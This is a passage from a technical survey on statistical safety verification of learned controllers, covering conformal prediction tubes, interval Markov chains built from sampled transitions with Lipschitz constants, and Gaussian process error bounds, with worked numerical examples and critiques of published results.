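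For the random walk x' = x + v, a tube certifies less than the true safety probability even with a perfect model. The noise has mean zero, so the best prediction is that the state stays where it started. For α = 0.1 and ten steps, a tube of constant width needs a radius of just under 0.6. From x = 0.25 it reaches no higher than 0.85, clear of the edge at 1, but it certifies a safety probability of only 0.9. A smaller α certifies a higher probability but widens the tube, which touches the edge at a radius of 0.75. The walk rises by more than 0.75 within ten steps with probability 0.0116, and by symmetry it falls by more than 0.75 with the same probability. The widest clear tube therefore contains the walk with probability 0.977, while the true safety probability is 0.9884. The gap arises because a fall of more than 0.75 counts as leaving the tube, even though the walk is still safe at −0.5.

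### Cart-poles, drones and other tests

Ma and colleagues tested the procedure in seven simulated settings: a cart balancing a pole, a car following a lane, drones in two and three dimensions, a second two-dimensional drone task with a curved safe-distance constraint, and two tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, CarGoal and HalfCheetah. They used 1,000 calibration runs and 2,000 further runs for verification, with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For the weighted maximum, they used 100 of the calibration runs to set the weights and the other 900 to set the threshold. They trained their own policies with ReCORS, a method that favours clear tubes, and compared them with policies from five existing methods for safe reinforcement learning. For each existing method, they plotted whichever kind of tube gave the better bound.

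In the cart-pole task, the pole has to stay within 0.2 radians of upright and the cart within 2.4 metres of the centre. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds. The ReCORS policy kept a high lower bound for at least 50 steps (2.5 seconds), while no competing policy had a useful bound past 20 steps (one second).

A policy that keeps the pole up with abrupt corrections may be safe but hard to predict, which makes its tube wide and its bound low. This result therefore doesn't show that the rival policies drop the pole. Unlike the other methods, ReCORS trains its policy for the test used to evaluate it. Ma and colleagues also measured how often each policy violated the constraints over much longer runs. ReCORS did far better than the rivals in some settings, but in others the best rival was about as safe.

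Two of the rivals, RESPO and CRPO, matched ReCORS on verified safety in the ordinary drone tasks. Ma and colleagues found that these drones had learned to stay almost still, and so earned close to the minimum reward. RESPO did the same in the task with the curved constraint. A hovering drone is easy to predict and does not run into anything, so its high safety bound may well be correct, but the bound does not measure whether the drone completes its task.

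The union bound and the weighted maximum gave nearly the same verified safety in most settings, and the union bound did better in the ordinary two-dimensional drone task. Ma and colleagues attribute this to errors that changed little over time, which often made the best weights nearly equal. They treat equal weights as corresponding to the union bound, but the two are not quite equivalent. With equal weights, the threshold is the 811th-smallest of 900 scores, each the largest error in its run. The union bound at 50 steps takes the second-largest of 1,000 errors at every step. A simpler explanation may be the formula's ceiling of 0.83, which both methods reach once all 2,000 tubes are clear.

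In the cart-pole, lane-following and ordinary drone tasks, the simulator ends an episode as soon as the system violates a constraint, so a calibration run that ends at step 12 has no recorded errors for steps 13 to 50. If analysts leave such runs out, the radii reflect only the runs that survived, and the coverage no longer applies to the deployed system. A sound calibration has to keep them, for example by giving each one an infinite score. Two such runs among 1,000 would make the 50-step union bound useless, because the second-largest error at the last step would be infinite. The weighted maximum would stay finite with up to 89 such runs among its 900.

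### Coverage on average and coverage from every start

The theorem of Ma and colleagues multiplies the share of clear tubes by 1 − α, on the reasoning that a system starting with a clear tube is safe as long as it stays in the tube, which it does with probability at least 1 − α. This requires the probability bound to hold from each start separately, and the theorem assumes that it holds "for every fixed initial state". The calibration cannot guarantee this, because it uses randomly drawn starts and so its 1 − α guarantee holds only on average over starts.

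The printed assumption also refers to the wrong event. It requires the tube from each start to miss the unsafe set with probability at least 1 − α. But once the model and the radii are fixed, whether the tube from a given start misses the unsafe set is not random, and the 2,000 verification starts are used to estimate how often it does. The assumption should instead require the true trajectory to stay inside the tube with probability at least 1 − α, since otherwise a tube that misses the unsafe set does not show that the real system is safe. The proof sketch appears to intend this. With this correction the product is valid, apart from the handling of δ, but only if coverage holds from every start.

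*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Predictions that are right for 95% of patients on average could still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right for more than 95% of the others. Similarly, a tube could contain 90% of all runs but none of the runs that start in some region of the state space.

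No calibration method can remove this possibility. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem of Vovk and of Lei and Wasserman about methods that guarantee coverage at each individual input, whatever the distribution of the data. Such a method must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, except for inputs that individually have positive probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction (2024)* includes a version for inputs drawn from a continuous distribution, in which the prediction set must contain each possible outcome, however implausible, with probability at least 1 − α.

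The reason is that samples leave gaps between starts, which is also why data alone can't determine worst-start safety. The system might jump somewhere unexpected from an untried start, so the prediction set has to include everywhere it might jump. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing (2026)* reaches the same conclusion by rewriting coverage at each input as average coverage over a larger family of distributions. If there are only a few possible starts, engineers can avoid the problem by calibrating separately for each one.

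Weakening the requirement hardly helps. One could require 90% coverage only within groups of starts that make up at least a tenth of the total. Calibrating for 99% average coverage achieves this, because even if all the failures fall in one such group, they make up at most a tenth of it. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the distribution. They get more useful results for groups of a restricted shape, such as all the inputs within some distance of a centre.

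Average coverage supports a lower bound on the safety probability equal to the share of starts with clear tubes minus α, not that share times 1 − α, because the runs that leave their tubes may all begin at starts with clear tubes. Suppose half of all starts have clear tubes, 10% of all runs leave their tubes, and every one of those runs begins in the clear half. Then 40% of all runs start with a clear tube and stay in it. If the system crashes in every other run, its safety probability is 0.40, while the product formula gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, even before any sampling error.

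The following comparison is a new calculation, not a result from the paper. It applies both formulas to the study's settings, with a sampling margin of 0.030 for the 2,000 starts. Only the printed formula includes the extra factor of 1 − δ = 0.95.

| Observed share of clear tubes | Printed formula | Share minus margin minus α |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.37 |

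The printed formula therefore understates the guaranteed safety probability when nearly all tubes are clear and overstates it when fewer than about 72% are. This flaw does not undermine the strongest results of Ma and colleagues, which lie in the first range, but it does affect the lower parts of their curves, where horizons are long or the tubes are wide.

The last column also assumes that the radii from this particular calibration set cover at least 90% of new runs, which the marginal rule does not guarantee. The stricter rule of Huang and colleagues would guarantee it with 95% confidence by using the 826th-smallest of the 900 scores instead of the 811th. The combined risk would then be at most 10%, with 5% from the calibration runs and 5% from the sample of starts.

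### One tube for all starts

Using a single tube for every start removes this difficulty. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023) pass the whole set of initial states through a learned network, calculate a region that contains all of its predictions, and widen that region by conformal radii. If the resulting tube does not intersect the unsafe set, a run from a random start is safe with at least the probability that it stays in the tube. The argument needs only average coverage, and the share of clear starts does not enter the bound. However, the tube has to be wide enough for every start at once, so a few starts near an obstacle can prevent any certificate.

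The tubes of Hashemi and colleagues require many calibration runs because they apply the union bound to every coordinate at every step. For a quadcopter with 12 coordinates and 50 steps, this divides the total failure probability among 600 bounds. If that total is 0.01, the conformal rule needs at least 59,999 calibration runs to give finite radii. Hashemi and colleagues report using 40,000, so their quadcopter tube at that level appears to lack its stated guarantee, though 40,000 runs are enough at 0.02. Their cruise-control example has 6 coordinates and needs 29,999 runs, so 40,000 is enough. They suggest switching to the score of Cleaveland and colleagues.

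Two later papers build on this approach. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) uses principal component analysis, a standard way of compressing correlated data, to make the calculation practical for complex systems. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) extends conformal tubes to deployment conditions that differ from those in the data.

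The method of Huang and colleagues also yields one tube for all starts, but its predicted region allows for every input in a given range instead of following one policy. They fit a linear model, or a separate local one for each step if the system is nonlinear, and calibrate only the gap between predicted and true states. With α = δ = 0.05, they need at least 59 calibration runs whatever the horizon. By the same arithmetic, counting needs 59 failure-free runs to certify a safety probability of 0.95. As they note, *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis (2026)* relates the conformal bounds to those from scenario optimization and the holdout method.

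### Whether the tube is worth having

The 1,000 calibration runs must be complete runs of the finished policy on the real system, or on a simulator standing in for it. If all of them were safe, an exact binomial bound would certify a safety probability of at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, without a model, a tube or verification starts. With α = 0.1, the tube can certify at most 0.87 from the same runs and 2,000 additional verification starts. The binomial bound would still be about 0.87 if 110 of the 1,000 runs had been unsafe.

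Most of the difference comes from α. Replacing Hoeffding's margin with the exact bound would raise the tube's figure only to 0.90. A smaller α would raise it further, but the wider tubes would start to touch the unsafe set. More fundamentally, the count includes every run that stays inside a clear tube, since all of these are safe, as well as safe runs that leave their tubes or whose tubes were never clear. Both methods give average-start safety, so counting safe runs is the better choice for anyone who wants only that number for one finished policy.

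Before a run begins, the tube also shows at which step and in which direction the system is likely to come closest to danger. An operator could reject starts whose tubes overlap the unsafe set. The safety probability over the accepted starts is then at least 1 − α/x, where x is the share accepted. With α = 0.1 and x = 0.8, that is 0.875. This bound holds for the accepted starts as a group and does not guarantee safety from any particular start, even one with a wide margin.

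Tubes also help with training. A small change to a policy usually leaves the number of safe runs unchanged, so a learning algorithm cannot use that count to work out how to improve the policy. But the distance between a tube and the unsafe set changes gradually. ReCORS predicts the radii with a second neural network, so the training algorithm can calculate how a change in the policy would affect that distance. ReCORS penalises the worst overlap with the unsafe set and lengthens the horizon as training proceeds. The predicted radii come with no guarantee, so Ma and colleagues calibrate on separate runs before they report a bound.

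The third use is checking new safety requirements. Whether a run stays in its tube does not depend on which states are unsafe, so one calibration covers any number of unsafe sets, including sets chosen after seeing the data. Each new set requires only a new estimate of the share of clear tubes, which takes a sample of starts and some computation but no further runs. With counting, engineers can re-score the recorded runs against each unsafe set, but they must list the sets beforehand and divide δ among them.

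This only works if the new requirement leaves the system's behaviour unchanged. The pole's limit can be tightened from 0.2 to 0.15 radians because the policy does not observe the limit, but it cannot be loosened because the recorded episodes ended at 0.2. In the ordinary drone tasks, the policy receives the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle, so moving an obstacle changes the policy's actions and the old tube no longer applies.

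### Longer horizons

Ma and colleagues present it as an advantage that their model serves any horizon, whereas earlier methods fix the horizon in advance. The model can predict any number of steps ahead by taking its own predictions as input, but the tube's guarantee covers only as many steps as the calibration runs. The radius at step 60, for example, comes from errors at step 60, and runs of 50 steps contain none. To extend the guarantee that far, engineers need new calibration runs of at least 60 steps under the same policy, and they could also use those runs to count how many stay safe for 60 steps. The model also differs less from earlier work than the claim suggests, because Hashemi and colleagues trained one-step networks in their experiments and chained them together.

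Adding up calibrated one-step errors to bound the error over a longer run requires a limit on how fast two nearby paths can separate. After even a small error, the policy picks its action from a slightly different state, and the system may amplify the difference at every later step. One-step coverage is also an average over the states in the calibration data, and a longer run may spend its time in states where the model is much worse.

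The fitted coefficients of a linear model give an estimate of that growth. When Huang and colleagues built their regions from one-step errors on the five-dimensional linear system, the region after only five steps had about eleven times the volume of the one they obtained by calibrating the accumulated error directly.

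## Interval Markov chains built from sampled transitions and a Lipschitz constant

One way to bound safety from the worst starting state is to divide the safe set into small cells and use samples to estimate how the system moves from cell to cell. A Lipschitz constant L, which limits how far nearby states can move apart in one step, extends these estimates to states between the samples. The resulting finite model gives a lower bound on the safety probability from every cell at once, including for starting states that nobody has tried.

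### Why a worst-start bound needs regularity

Suppose engineers study the system x' = x/2 + v, where v is normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 and the safe set is [−1, 1]. They record transitions from 201 starting states spaced 0.01 apart. From any starting state in the safe set, the probability of leaving the set within ten steps is below one in a million.

A second system behaves identically, except that it jumps to 5 from every state between 0.002 and 0.008. It would produce the same recordings, but its safety probability from the worst starting state is zero, so zero is the only sound bound that the recordings alone can justify.

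Counting failures in complete runs from random starts would reveal the difference, since roughly 15% of ten-step runs of the second system enter the gap and fail.

A known Lipschitz constant rules out the second system. Its successors from 0 and from 0.005 are about 5 apart under the same noise, so L would have to be around 1,000, whereas the first system has L = 1/2. The engineers need a number that limits how steep the climb can be, because a continuous system could still climb to 5 and come back down inside the gap.

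### From samples to probability intervals

*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) builds such a model from recorded transitions and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants. Each record contains a state, an action and the next state, but not the noise that produced it. *DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) turns the construction into a software tool that collects its own transitions from a resettable simulator, which can start from any chosen state.

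For the random walk x' = x + v, one could divide [−1, 1] into twenty cells of width 0.1. If a simulated step from 0.25, the centre of the cell from 0.2 to 0.3, lands at 0.33, the same noise would take every state in that cell to between 0.28 and 0.38, because each state is at most 0.05 from the centre and the walk has L = 1. One can compute this interval without observing the noise.

The tool repeats this many times for each starting cell and keeps two counts for each target cell. The sure count is the number of widened successors that lie entirely inside the target, and the possible count is the number that touch it. The widened successor at 0.33 touches two cells and lies inside neither, so it raises the possible count of each by one and leaves all sure counts unchanged. For every state in the starting cell, the number of the same noise draws that would take it to the target lies between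 the two counts.

Exact binomial bounds then turn the sure count into a lower limit on the transition probability and the possible count into an upper limit. Suppose 300 of 1,000 widened successors are surely inside a target and 420 are possibly inside. With 95% confidence, the probability of moving to that target is between 0.27 and 0.45 from every state in the starting cell.

The final bound relies on all the intervals at once, so the method divides δ among them. In their main experiment, Nazeri and colleagues allowed each interval an error probability of 0.05/10,000, which would widen the interval in this example to between 0.24 and 0.49.

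When no sample reaches a cell, the exact upper limit on the probability of moving there is small but still positive, so in principle the model must allow a jump from any cell to any other. In the worst case, many of these small probabilities can add up to a large one. DARSY avoids this by drawing two independent batches of samples for each starting cell and action. It uses the first, smaller batch to choose a box of likely targets and the second to compute the intervals for the cells in that box. A single additional interval covers all moves outside the box, which DARSY treats as failures.

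The 2025 experiment seems to have skipped this step. In it, a car had to reach a parking area without hitting obstacles, with random errors in its speed and steering. The model had 144 cells and 827 cell-action pairs, but only 8,199 transitions, or about ten per pair. It apparently gave transitions to the remaining cells a probability of zero. With about 1,275 samples behind each interval, the exact upper limit on the probability of an unseen transition would be about 0.01, and each pair has more than 130 unseen transitions. The car probably makes such long jumps very rarely, but if the model leaves them out, the stated 95% confidence does not follow from the samples.

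### The worst case over all the intervals

The finished model is an interval Markov chain if the policy is fixed, and an interval Markov decision process if there are still actions to choose. To get a sound bound, one assumes the most dangerous transition probabilities that the intervals allow. Suppose that a model has a safe cell at the centre, a safe cell at the edge and one unsafe state, with these intervals:

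| From | To centre | To edge | To unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Edge | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.05 to 0.2 |

Let the horizon be two steps. As with a known kernel, the calculation starts from the last step. With one step left, the system can fail only by moving directly to the unsafe state, so the highest possible failure probability is 0.1 from the centre and 0.2 from the edge.

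With two steps left, the other destinations matter too. Starting from the centre, rank them by risk: the unsafe state has risk 1, the edge 0.2 and the centre 0.1. First give each destination its lower limit, which uses up 0 + 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 of the probability. Then hand out the remaining 0.3 in order of risk. The unsafe state takes 0.1 and reaches its upper limit, and the edge takes the other 0.2 and reaches 0.3. The worst failure probability is therefore

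0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22,

and the system is safe from the centre with probability at least 0.78. The same steps give at least 0.66 from the edge.

The ordering gives the exact worst case, because moving probability from a less risky destination to a riskier one can only raise the failure probability. The three upper limits add up to 1.3, so no real system could have them all, and using them together would overstate the failure probability as 0.25. Reversing the order gives the best case, a safety probability of 0.995 from the centre. The intervals therefore place the safety probability between 0.78 and 0.995.

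The recursion can use a different distribution each time the system returns to a cell. This is necessary because the system may be at a different point of the cell on each visit, and its true transition probabilities depend on that point. If every interval is correct, the distributions the recursion allows always include the true one, so its result cannot exceed the true safety probability.

### Coarse cells, fine cells and blocks

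Dividing the safe set into cells loses information even when the kernel is known. For the ten-step random walk, Laurenti and Lahijanian obtained a lower bound of 0.751 with cells of width 0.1 and 0.975 with cells of width 0.02, while the true safety probability from the worst starting point is 0.9884. The recursion in effect places the walk at the most dangerous point of its cell at every step. With the wider cells, this can push the walk outward by about 0.05 per step, or 0.5 over ten steps.

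With sampled transitions, narrower cells alone do not solve the problem. The walk has L = 1, so a successor sampled from the centre of a cell widens to exactly one cell width. It then fits inside a target cell only if the sample landed exactly at the target's centre, which has probability zero. Every sure count, and therefore every lower limit, is zero. The widened successor touches a target whenever the sample lands within half a cell of it, so with fine cells the upper limits approach twice the true probabilities.

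The worst distribution can then give zero probability to half of the possible noise values and double the probability of the rest. Under this distribution, a walk from 0.25 could move outward at every step, by 0.08 on average. A new calculation for this case gives a ten-step safety bound of at most 0.42, even with unlimited samples and arbitrarily narrow cells.

A lower limit of zero also lets the worst distribution remove a transition altogether. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) show in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* that this invalidates some standard verification techniques for requirements over an infinite horizon. For safety over a fixed number of steps, the recursion remains valid but the bound is weaker.

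Nazeri and colleagues solve this by dividing each starting cell into smaller pieces, which they call voxels, and leaving the targets as they are. With ten voxels per cell, a widened successor of the walk is a tenth as wide as a target and fits inside one about 90% of the time. The method computes an interval for each voxel and gives the cell the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit among them. In the car experiment, where the position also has L = 1, one voxel per cell gave no useful bound, but four and nine gave useful ones.

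DARSY instead keeps the starting cells small and adds larger targets. It groups neighbouring cells into blocks and computes a second layer of intervals for the probability of landing in each block. A widened successor that straddles two cells of the same block is still certain to be inside that block. Each block also needs only one allowance for rare events, rather than one per cell. The recursion allows only distributions that satisfy both layers, so the worst-case distribution can no longer double the probability of every outward move.

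If the random walk's cells are 0.002 wide and grouped into blocks of ten, unlimited samples give each block's probability to within 10% of its true value. This reduces the outward push from 0.08 to about 0.008 per step. Rearranging probability within a block can add at most a quarter of the block's width, or 0.005. Using narrower cells and putting more of them in each block reduces both errors but requires sampling from more cells.

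### Bounds and run times

Badings and colleagues tested DARSY on thirteen tasks with ten simulated systems, using a laptop and a confidence of 99.9%. Some tasks required only safety over a fixed number of steps. Others required the system to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states, which the table calls reach-avoid. The tool chose the policy in every case. Each entry gives the lower bound without blocks and then with them:

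| Task | Cells | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 1 coordinate, safety | 101 | 0.021 / 0.246 | 0.302 / 0.696 | 0.548 / 0.800 |
| Temperature, 2 coordinates, safety | 144 | 0.768 / 0.767 | 0.973 / 0.973 | 0.997 / 0.997 |
| Temperature, 4 coordinates, safety | 20,736 | 0.617 / 0.633 | 0.958 / 0.959 | 0.995 / 0.995 |
| Pendulum, Gaussian noise, reach-avoid | 40,200 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.146 | 0.622 / 0.743 |
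| Mountain car, reach-avoid | 250,500 | 0.055 / 0.059 | 0.770 / 0.772 | 0.974 / 0.974 |

The sample counts are per combination of cell and action, so the totals are very large. The temperature task with four coordinates has 16 actions, and its last column required about 33 billion simulated transitions. Building the model took 23 minutes without blocks and 83 minutes with them, probably because the second model exceeded the laptop's memory.

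Blocks helped greatly with the one-coordinate temperature system and the pendulum with Gaussian noise, but made little difference elsewhere. They can lower the bound slightly, as in the second row, because they add intervals and δ must be divided among all of them.

The second row also shows where the loss can come from. Its model has about 21,300 intervals, so each can be wrong with probability at most 0.001/21,300. If none of 1,000 samples leaves the box of likely targets, the exact upper limit on the probability of leaving it is still 0.0174 per step. The tool's example code sets a safety horizon of 15 steps. If this task does too, (1 − 0.0174)^15 = 0.768, which equals the reported bound. Nearly all of the missing 0.232 would then allow for events that never occurred in the samples, which would explain why ten times as many samples almost eliminate it.

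For a single starting state, simulating whole runs and counting the safe ones takes far less work than building an interval Markov chain. Badings and colleagues also simulated each chosen policy 1,000 times, and in the one-coordinate safety task 99.3% of the runs were safe. Those runs give an exact binomial lower bound of about 0.98 on the safety probability at 99.9% confidence, compared with DARSY's best bound of 0.800 for the same task. But the simulation bound applies only to that starting state, while DARSY's model gives a bound for every cell.

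### The cost of dimension

The temperature tasks with two, three and four coordinates divide each coordinate into twelve parts. The number of cells therefore grows from 144 to 1,728 to 20,736, and the number of transitions in the model from about 21,000 to 3 million to 430 million. The 12-coordinate quadcopter of Hashemi and colleagues would need almost 9 trillion cells at the same resolution.

If the noise affects each coordinate independently, the model can be much smaller. The probability of landing in a rectangular cell is then the product of the probabilities of landing in the cell's range along each coordinate. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates one set of intervals per coordinate. With κ divisions along each of n coordinates, a full model stores 2κ^(2n) interval limits per action and a factored one stores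 2nκ^(n+1). For n = 4 and κ = 30, the factored model is smaller by a factor of 6,750.

The measured savings were smaller because both programs leave out transitions that they treat as negligible. For a robot moving in the plane, with four coordinates and 810,000 cells, the memory required fell from 80.2 to 3.4 gigabytes, a factor of almost 24. The full model did not fit in the test computer's 18 gigabytes. Building the factored model took more than two hours, with 25,000 samples for each cell and action, and it gave a lower bound of 0.868 on the probability of reaching the goal.

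Factoring also improves the bounds from a given number of samples, because a widened successor only has to fit inside the target range along one coordinate at a time and δ is divided among fewer intervals. For a wheeled vehicle with three coordinates, factoring the model raised the lower bound from 0.001 to 0.268 with 1,000 samples per cell and action, the largest gain in the experiments. The bound rose from 0.563 to 0.760 with 5,000 samples and from 0.861 to 0.922 with 25,000.

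Independence is a strong additional assumption. Suppose an obstacle occupies one corner of a room, and a drone lands within the obstacle's range along each of two coordinates with probability 0.1. The drone hits the obstacle with probability 0.01 if the coordinates are independent, but with probability up to 0.1 if the same gust determines both movements. A factored model could therefore underestimate the risk of collision by a factor of ten. The car in the 2025 experiment violates the assumption because its errors in speed and steering affect both position coordinates. In the 2026 vehicle experiment, only the heading was noisy. Nazeri and colleagues note that a different choice of coordinates can sometimes restore independence.

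Factoring does not reduce the number of starting cells, and the method still has to sample from each one. The planar robot has nine actions, so its largest experiment used about 180 billion transitions. A simulator can supply them, but nobody could place a physical robot in 810,000 states thousands of times each, especially when some are close to a crash.

### Verifying a given neural policy

These tools mostly search for a good policy of their own, one that uses the same action throughout each cell or voxel. Two states in the same region then differ only in position, so the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics for a fixed action is enough to bound how much the dynamics differ between them.

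A neural network that someone has already trained may choose a different action at every point of a cell. If L_X limits the effect of a change in state, L_U the effect of a change in action, and L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the policy, then the closed loop satisfies

L ≤ L_X + L_U · L_π.

The verifier can then sample transitions under the network and widen each successor using this larger constant. If L_X = 1, L_U = 0.1 and L_π = 50, the closed-loop bound is 6, so the voxels must be one-sixth as wide to keep the successors as narrow as they would be with L = 1. With four coordinates, that means 1,296 times as many voxels.

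The formula can also be very pessimistic, because it ignores the direction of the policy's effect. For the earlier system x' = x + a + v under the policy a = −x/2, it gives 1 + 1 × 1/2 = 1.5, while the true constant of the closed loop is 1/2. The policy's corrections bring nearby states closer together, but the formula adds their effect as if they pushed the states apart. Someone who does not know the dynamics may be unable to justify the smaller constant.

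Many networks score a short list of actions and take the highest-scoring one. Such a policy switches abruptly between neighbouring states, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. A verifier can instead use software to find every action the network might take in a cell, then estimate intervals for each of those actions separately, using only L_X. The recursion uses the most dangerous of these actions. The bound is sound because the network's actual choice is always among them. In cells where the network always picks the same action, this worst-case treatment does not loosen the bound.

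Engineers could also round the state to the centre of its cell before giving it to the network. The action is then constant in each cell, and the standard construction applies directly. However, the resulting bound holds for the rounded controller, so they would have to deploy that controller instead of the original.

If the model includes every action, its guarantee holds for all cell-by-cell policies at once, so one can compare many of them on the same samples and keep the best without dividing δ among them, as one must when counting. Verifying a single policy takes fewer samples, because each cell needs samples only for the actions that policy might take there. In the four-coordinate temperature task, a policy with one action per cell would need a sixteenth as many samples as the model with every action.

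### Where the Lipschitz constant comes from

The confidence level accounts for unlucky samples but not for a wrong value of L. Suppose the true system is x' = 1.2x + v, where v has a standard deviation of 0.1, but an engineer believes L = 1. For the cell from 0.7 to 0.8, the engineer samples from the centre, 0.75, where the expected successor is 0.9, and widens each successor by 0.05. As samples accumulate, the upper limit on the probability of leaving the safe set at the top approaches 0.309, but the true probability from 0.8 is 0.345. More data would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong answer, because the interval keeps shrinking around values that are too low.

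A value of L that is too large is safe but may produce a useless bound, so users have a reason to choose the smallest value they believe is safe. Badings and colleagues suggest deriving L from expert knowledge, or from the worst case of equations with unknown parameters. Given a prior distribution over the dynamics, users can also calculate a confidence interval for L.

In the benchmarks, the Lipschitz constants come from systems whose equations are known. DARSY's pendulum example uses four, which bound how strongly the current angle and speed each affect the next angle and speed. The constant for the angle's effect on the next speed is 1.5. The pendulum equations in Nazeri and colleagues (2026) give the same value, because gravity changes the acceleration by at most 15 per radian and the time step is 0.1 seconds. The sampling algorithm does not use the equations directly, but calculating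 this constant requires a good deal of knowledge about the pendulum.

Estimating L from data is difficult because samples don't show how steeply the dynamics change between the tested states, which is also why L is needed. If a simulator can repeat the same noise from two different states, the distance between the two successors divided by the distance between the states gives a lower bound on L. This bound can prove that a proposed value is too small, but not that it is large enough. Methods for estimating L from samples therefore assume something more about the dynamics, such as a limit on how quickly the slope can change.

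Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, do not require a known Lipschitz constant and estimate everything from data. They use kernel density estimation, which approximates the probability density of the next state by placing a small smooth bump on each observed transition and adding up the bumps. Their Lipschitz constant describes how fast this density changes rather than how far apart two successors can be. The noise distribution can be unknown and have very heavy tails, but the density must exist and have bounded derivatives up to third order. A system without noise has no such density, but the method of widened successors can still handle it.

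Zhang and Soudjani prove that the errors in the transition probabilities and in the estimated constant shrink at the rate n^(−1/(3 + d)), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of coordinates. Halving the error takes 16 times as many samples with one coordinate, 128 times with four and about 33,000 times with twelve. The result is asymptotic, because it drops terms that vanish only as n goes to infinity. It shows that the estimated safety probability approaches the right value, but gives no sound lower bound for any particular n.

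## Gaussian process regression with a bound on the complexity of the dynamics

Engineers who are willing to assume that the dynamics are very smooth, and not just Lipschitz, can learn them from far fewer samples. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*, built an interval Markov decision process from 1,000 recorded transitions, where DARSY used millions or billions. They extended the method in a preprint, *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression* (Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues, 2022), and Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues (2025) revised it for a journal under the same title. (Skovbekk is Jackson's later name.)

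The systems in these papers follow x' = f(x), where f is unknown but deterministic. Only the measurements of x' are noisy.

### Predictions from three recorded steps

Gaussian process regression treats f as if someone had drawn it at random from a family of functions whose values at any set of states are jointly normal. A kernel κ(x, y) gives the covariance between f(x) and f(y). The papers use the squared-exponential kernel, which for one coordinate and a length scale of 1 is

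κ(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/2).

The kernel equals 1 when the two states coincide, 0.88 when they are 0.5 apart and 0.14 when they are 2 apart. A measurement at one state is therefore informative about nearby states but provides little information about distant ones.

Let K be the table of kernel values between all pairs of recorded states, k(x) the list of kernel values between x and each recorded state, y the list of measured successors, and λ a noise parameter. The prediction at x, called the posterior mean, and its standard deviation are

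μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ(x) = √( κ(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x) ).

Suppose that engineers start a system at −1, 0 and 1 and measure the successors −0.5, 0 and 0.5. With λ = 0.01, the first formula reduces to

μ(x) = 0.572 × (κ(x, 1) − κ(x, −1)).

At x = 0.5 this is 0.572 × (0.882 − 0.325) = 0.319. The second formula gives σ(0.5) = √(1 − 0.975) = 0.158. At the recorded states σ is about 0.1. At x = 3, far from all the data, it is 0.99, close to its value of 1 before any measurement.

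### An error bound for every state at once

The standard deviation describes the uncertainty of someone who really believes that f came from the random family. A sound bound has to hold for one fixed, unknown f. Skovbekk and colleagues use a theorem by Chowdhury and Gopalan: with probability at least 1 − δ over the measurement noise,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for every x in the domain,

where β = B + R √(2(Γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

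- B is an upper bound on the norm of f, a measure of its complexity relative to the kernel.
- R limits the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R.
- Γ is an upper bound on the information gain, which measures how much the best-placed set of d measurements could reveal about f.

The theorem also fixes the noise parameter at λ = 1 + 2/d. Skovbekk and colleagues bound the information gain by d × ln(1 + s/λ), where s is the largest value of κ(x, x). With 2,000 measurements and R = 0.01, the second term of β is then about 0.53. This term grows roughly with the square root of d, and noise ten times larger would raise it to 5.3.

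The earlier versions multiplied all of β by R/√λ. For noise of 0.01, this makes the bound about a hundred times too small. With perfect measurements the bound would be zero, which would wrongly imply that a few points determine f everywhere. The 2025 version drops the factor, but the 2020 and 2022 results depend on it.

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, avoid the information gain by calculating the second term from the states actually recorded. For λ below 1, a later form given by Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, is

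β = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

For the three records, with R = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives β = B + 0.43. The largest possible error then depends mostly on B:

| State x | Prediction μ | σ | Error if B = 2 | Error if B = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.319 | 0.158 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.494 | 0.099 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

If B = 2, three measurements are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that every state in the safe set [−1, 1] has its successor between −0.77 and 0.77, so the system never leaves the safe set. If B = 4, the successor of 0.5 could be as high as 1.02, so the same measurements can't rule out that the system leaves the safe set from that state.

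### What the norm bound claims

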